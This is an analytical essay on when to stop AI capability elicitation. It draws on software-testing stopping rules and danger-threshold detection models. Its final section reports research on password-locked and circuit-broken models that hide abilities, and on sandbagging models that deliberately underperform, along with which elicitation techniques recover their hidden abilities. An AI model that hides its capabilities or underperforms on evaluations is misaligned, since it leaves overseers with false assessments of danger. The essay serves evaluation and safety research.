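Two evaluators could agree on how to separate one discovery from another and still disagree about when to stop. A company that wants a better product needs to know whether another round of elicitation would raise the score enough to pay for itself. Someone checking a model for dangerous abilities may not care how many discoveries or points are left, as long as none would take the model past a certain level.

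### Four meanings

"Remaining capability" can mean the number of discoveries left, the score left to gain, the chance that the next unit of effort finds anything, or the chance that further effort reaches a capability level that somebody has judged dangerous. The table gives estimates of all four for the constructed record, in which five rounds of work raised one model's score from 30 to 61.

| Quantity | What supplies it | Estimate after round 5 |
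|---|---|---|
| Discoveries left | A count of newly solved tasks, records or technique families | 3.1 tasks |
| Score left | The score itself, or rises recorded with their sizes | 1 point |
| Chance that the next round finds anything | Any of the counts | 60% for a new task, 45% for a new technique family |
| Chance of reaching a dangerous level | Crossings of that level | 61.5 in the next round, 65 never |

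The percentages come from the fitted curves. If a curve predicts m discoveries in the next round, the Poisson chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m). The curve for newly solved tasks predicts m = 0.93. New technique families appeared at a steady rate of 0.6 per round, but counting web search and the folder of papers as one family lowers the chance of another new family from 45% to 5%.

When all finds are worth about the same, the chance of another find is enough to decide whether to stop. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) gives an example in which reading one document costs £5 of an analyst's time and finding a relevant one saves £200 in litigation. Reading another document then pays if it has more than a 2.5% chance of being relevant. Newly solved tasks might fit this pattern if they are much alike, but score gains don't, because the next one could be half a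 point or 12 points.

The same work points out that stopping is certainly right once even perfect information would be worth less than the next observation costs. If a model has already passed the level at which its developer would withhold it, finding its exact ceiling would not change that decision, so the evaluator can stop however much capability remains to be elicited.

Stopping early is riskier when successes are rare. A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a task has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. *Knowing When to Stop* therefore makes its stopping rule stricter when the estimated success rate is below 1%. By default, it multiplies the width of the uncertainty interval by five before checking whether the interval is narrow enough. If no attempt has succeeded yet, the stricter rule requires roughly five times as many attempts before stopping.

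### Whether another round pays

Software engineers have had stopping rules based on cost for decades. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains one that Dalal and Mallows published in 1988. It assumes that each bug has the same chance μ per day of turning up, that a day of testing costs f, and that finding a bug before release saves c. Testing should stop at time t once the number of bugs found, k, satisfies

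k ≤ (f/c)(e^(μt) − 1)/μ

At that point, the expected number of bugs left is f/(cμ), so another day of testing should find about f/c of them, just enough to cover the day's cost. In a simulated program with 1,250 bugs, finding five bugs covered the cost of one day of testing. The rule stopped testing after 82 days, with 989 bugs found and 261 left. If finding one bug had covered a day's cost, the rule would have continued testing until about 52 were left.

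A company could apply similar reasoning to the score. Suppose a round of elicitation costs $10,000 and each extra point is worth $30,000. Another round is worth running if it adds more than a third of a point. In the constructed record, round 6 is expected to add half a point and round 7 a quarter, so the company should stop after round 6.

Rules that look only one step ahead can stop too soon when one discovery enables another, as a command line does for debugging advice. According to *Reliability-estimation and stopping-rules for software testing, based on repeated appearances of bugs*, Dalal and Mallows's rule and two other one-step rules work well for software with many relatively small bugs. An elicitation record with a few large gains is harder for such rules to handle.

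The cost of a missed discovery can matter more than the curve. In *Efficient Stopping Rules for Quantitative Security Testing of Cyber-Attacks*, Simmons, Sahinoglu and Matis tried a one-step rule on 46 attacks spread over 2,187 tests. They assumed that each test cost $20 and that fixing a problem cost $10 during testing and $50 later. With their settings, the rule stopped after 11 tests, having found 20 attacks, and they calculated a saving of $42,480. But running every test would have been cheaper if each of the 26 missed attacks had cost more than about $1,700, and few people would put the cost of missing a dangerous capability as low as $50.

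Some reliability researchers have also moved from counting the bugs left to estimating their total size. *Size biased Multinomial Modelling of detection data in Software testing* (2024) calls this a better measure of reliability, because a bug that hardly any input reaches does little harm. Dey and Chakraborty (2022), in *Estimating Software Reliability Using Size-biased Modelling*, define a bug's size S as the number of inputs that would pass through it during the program's lifetime. If each such input has a probability r of revealing the bug, the chance of detection is

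p = 1 − (1 − r)^S

They applied the model to a commercial program after four phases of testing, with 8,757 test inputs in all. It estimated 348 bugs in total, including those already found, and a remaining size of 703 inputs (95% interval 457 to 1,006). Their rule was to stop when the remaining size had at least a 95% chance of being below 100. Meeting that threshold would take about 36,000 more tests, four times as many as the testers had already run.

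The remaining score plays the same role in elicitation, but the formula for p may not carry over. The formula assumes that big bugs are easier to find, and Dey and Chakraborty make the same assumption about oil fields, where drillers tend to reach the largest first. But an elicitation technique can be both powerful and hard to think of. For example, the attack method that mapped how information moved through AI agents succeeded far more often than the standard methods, but it had to be invented first. A model that assumes large gains come early will underestimate the chance of finding another large gain later.

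### Recording when each gain comes and how large it is

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between counting rises and measuring the score. A record can list when each rise came and how large it was. Statisticians call this a marked point process, in which the points are the times and the marks are the sizes. The expected further gain is then

G = Σ λᵣsᵣ

where λᵣ is the expected number of rises in future round r, sᵣ is their mean size, and the sum runs over all the future rounds that the evaluator might pay for.

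The constructed record has one rise per round, with sizes of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 points. If rises keep coming at this rate and halving in size, their number has no limit, but all future rises together will add only 1 point. The sizes therefore suggest that elicitation is nearly over, even though a count of rises alone would suggest that it has barely begun.

This result depends on how fast the sizes shrink. Suppose the rise in round r were 16/r points instead. The sizes would be 16, 8, 5.3, 4 and 3.2, which also shrink towards zero, but their sum would have no limit except the test's maximum score. The two patterns are identical for the first two rounds. Without noise, they are easy to tell apart by round 5, but differences of one or two points between real scores could easily be due to chance.

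Simmons and colleagues use a simpler version, the compound Poisson process, in which the sizes are independent draws from one distribution. That would be a poor choice for this record, where the average rise is 6.2 points. A model with no trend in size would predict 6.2 more points in every round and a score above 100 within seven rounds. An elicitation model has to let the sizes change with effort, which means estimating at least one more number from a short record.

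The mean gain also isn't enough for every decision. Suppose that, besides the shrinking rises, each round has a 5% chance of finding a technique that adds ten points. The expected gain over the next ten rounds increases from 1 point to about 6, and the chance of passing 65 increases from zero to 40%. Five rounds would contain no such find 77% of the time, so a typical record would show no sign of this possibility. A steady stream of small rises is therefore weak evidence against a rare large one. A count of technique families could help here, because it provides some evidence of how often new kinds of method appear, which is an input to the rate-and-size model.

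### Counting only crossings of a danger level

If a decision depends on whether a model passes a stated level, an evaluator might count only crossing that level as a discovery. Small rises below the level then don't count, however many there are, and it no longer matters whether gains are measured in percentages or log-odds, or which technique deserves the credit.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model testing of this kind. Their estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test has revealed. Tests can miss a capability but can't find one that isn't there. If the true level is Y, the chance that the estimate is no higher than y is

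F(y) = exp(−∫r(u)du), with u running from y to Y

where r(u) measures how sensitive the tests are at danger level u. The estimate stays at or below y only if every test between y and Y misses. When the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance of noticing that a model has passed the danger level y* is

1 − e^(−k(Y − y*))

This is zero when the model crosses the level and grows as the model moves further past it. On average, the estimate is about 1/k below the true value.

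In one of their examples, danger rises by one unit per time step from 0 to 10 and crosses the danger level at 5. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other (k = 2 and k = 0.5 reproduce their results). The more sensitive tests detect the crossing after half a step on average. The weaker tests miss it just under 10% of the time, and take 1.5 steps on average when they detect it. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above a danger of 6, because nobody has built harder tests, the weaker set misses the crossing 40% of the time. If the danger level is also in that poorly tested range, each set misses the crossing more than 80% of the time.

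Danger rises in this model because developers release more capable AI systems. During elicitation, the AI system stays the same while the effort grows. The formula can still describe elicitation if extra effort raises k. Suppose an AI system is one unit past the danger level and k is 0.5. One team would miss the crossing 61% of the time, and two teams working independently would both miss it 37% of the time. Bova and colleagues warn that the sensitivity of real evaluations is hard to infer. Their model also assumes there are no false alarms, which noisy scores would produce.

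Whether a model has crossed a level can also depend on how many tokens it can use per attempt. AISI measures cybersecurity tasks by how long a human would take and estimates the task length at which the best models succeed 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the estimate is roughly two hours, and with 50 million it is 14 hours. If a danger level were set at eight-hour tasks, the best models would be well below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

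The score curve fitted to the constructed record has a ceiling of 62 and predicts that the model will reach 61.5 in the next round and never reach 65. Both forecasts are much less certain than they sound. If each point counts as one event, the 95% limits on the remaining gain are 0.2 and 5.9 points, so the model might never reach 61.5, or it might reach 65.

The serious objection to counting only crossings is that they are too few to fit a curve. A single level gives at most one crossing, and the evaluator needs the forecast before it happens. Five rounds without a crossing are very weak evidence that one is unlikely, because even with a 45% chance in each round, there would be none about 5% of the time. Bova and colleagues argue that an evaluator who watches only the danger level may see no upward trend as capability approaches it, conclude that the level is far away and invest less in the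 tests that would detect the crossing.

Adding lower levels helps somewhat. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer's policy that sets "alert thresholds" intended to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next risk assessment. The developer can adjust these thresholds if progress speeds up. But three or four levels still give only three or four events, so danger-level crossings seem more useful as the outcome to forecast than as the data. The evaluator would record every rise and its size, fit the rate-and-size model to these records, and estimate the chance that the total passes a danger level.

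### Testing the definitions on a shared outcome

Statisticians often choose between models by their likelihood, the probability that each fitted model gives to the observed data. This doesn't work across event definitions, because each definition turns the same record into different data. In the constructed record, the Goel–Okumoto curve for score points gives the observed counts a probability of about one in 3,700. The curve for technique families, with web search and the folder merged, gives its own counts a probability of about one in 27. That probability is higher only because the family curve is fitted to two events instead of 31 points. Recording the same score gains in tenths of a point lowers their probability to about one in a million, though the fitted curve hasn't changed.

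A fair test needs an outcome that all the definitions can predict. The analyst could fit each definition to the first part of a record and use it to predict a later result, such as the final score or whether that score passes a given level. For the constructed record, the table gives each definition's prediction of the score after round 5, based on the first three rounds, which end at a score of 58.

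| Fitted to rounds 1–3 | How the forecast becomes points | Predicted score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Already in points | 61 | 0 |
| Rises with their sizes | One rise per round, sizes halving | 61 | 0 |
| Newly solved tasks | 1.33 points per task, as in round 3 | 63.6 | +2.6 |
| Newly solved tasks | 2.33 points per task, the average so far | 67.8 | +6.8 |
| Rises without their sizes | 9.33 points per rise, the average so far | 76.7 | +15.7 |

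The top two rows are exactly right because the gains in the example halve, so their accuracy here is not evidence that they would forecast best on real data. The two rows for newly solved tasks use the same fitted curve, which predicts 4.2 new tasks where the record has three, but they convert tasks to points differently. In any such test, a poor forecast might therefore come from the conversion rather than the event definition. Forecasting the number of new tasks instead would move the problem to the score curve, whose forecasts would then need converting. It would be fairer to test on several outcomes and give most weight to the one that matters for the decision.

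Reliability researchers test rival curves by how well they predict later failures. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) calls this the most important and hardest test of a model. It compares the predicted number of failures with the actual number at the end, and plots the relative error against the share of test time covered by the model's data. An evaluator could run the same test using data from the first 20%, 40% and 60% of the elicitation effort, which would show how early each definition becomes useful.

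*Software reliability prediction a multi modelling approach* describes two other checks, one of which looks for consistent bias. Each time a failure occurs, the analyst records the probability that the model had assigned to a failure occurring that soon. If the predictions are sound, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Values clustered near 0 mean that failures keep occurring sooner than predicted, which is common with the Jelinski–Moranda model. In elicitation, the same pattern would show that a definition leads to consistent underestimates of the remaining capability.

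The other check multiplies the probabilities that each of two models assigned in advance to the actual outcomes in a series of predictions, then compares the two products. Suppose two event definitions are each used to forecast whether the score will pass 60 by round 5. If the first gives a probability of 80% and the second 40%, and the score does pass, the ratio is 2 to 1 in favour of the first. One record allows only a few such predictions, so a convincing comparison would need records from many models and tests. The comparison also needs to account for definitions that give no forecast. It could report how often this happens, as Huynh does for an automated audit of reliability models that withheld a verdict on five of 174 valid inputs.

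The software results suggest that no single event definition will work best in every case. The multi-model study found that some curves predict badly on every data set, that the accuracy of the others varies between data sets, and that the most accurate curve often changes as more data arrive. Abdel-ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986), in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, likewise advise users to choose a model for each application instead of looking for the best one overall. Suitable elicitation data may become available, as AISI is developing methods to forecast results at high token budgets from cheaper runs.

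### Models with a known hidden ability

Prediction tests can check a forecast of the next few rounds but not an estimated ceiling, because nobody can run elicitation forever to see where the gains stop. Researchers can get around this by training a model to hide an ability that it demonstrably has.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. An evaluator without the password tries to recover the ability, and the researchers compare the result with the score the model gets with the password, which serves as a known ceiling. To test event definitions, the evaluator would also log every gain, fit a curve for each definition partway through, and see which curve's estimate came closest to the password score.

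Fine-tuning on good example answers usually got near the ceiling. A single example was often enough to recover most of the ability on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama-7B, scores rose above Llama-7B's own level but often stopped far below the ceiling, however many examples the researchers added. An analyst who fitted a curve to those scores would have mistaken the method's limit for the model's. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to check answers, worked less reliably. It did badly on mathematics when the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution.

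*The Elicitation Game* (2025) made the hidden ability harder to reach. It compared ordinary password-locked models with a new kind based on circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts the internal activity behind an ability. The techniques tested were prompting, activation steering (changing the model's internal activity as it runs) and fine-tuning. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the actual ability of both kinds of model, but steering failed. On writing code, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible. An evaluator with only prompting and steering would have seen the coding score of those models level off below their known ability.

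The hidden ability in these models is only partly like ordinary undiscovered ability. A password lock can be one simple rule inside the model, whereas other abilities may stay hidden for more complicated reasons. When given the password, Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models also imitated a model trained specifically to do the task well, which may have made the hidden ability easier to recover. In a small experiment, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it later.

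A bigger problem for discovery curves is that locked abilities tend to return all at once. Fine-tuning on one subject often restored other subjects too, even when each had its own password. One successful method can then produce nearly the whole gain, which leaves no series of discoveries to fit. A better test would need several abilities that stay hidden independently. The password score is also a ceiling only for a particular setup. Web search or further training could take the model past it, so a higher fitted ceiling isn't necessarily wrong.

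*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, cautions that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. It used ten models and one team of testers, too few to estimate detection rates. If an event definition led to a badly wrong estimate of a password-locked model's ceiling, it would be hard to trust on other models. A correct estimate would be only limited evidence for the definition, because the test is fairly easy.
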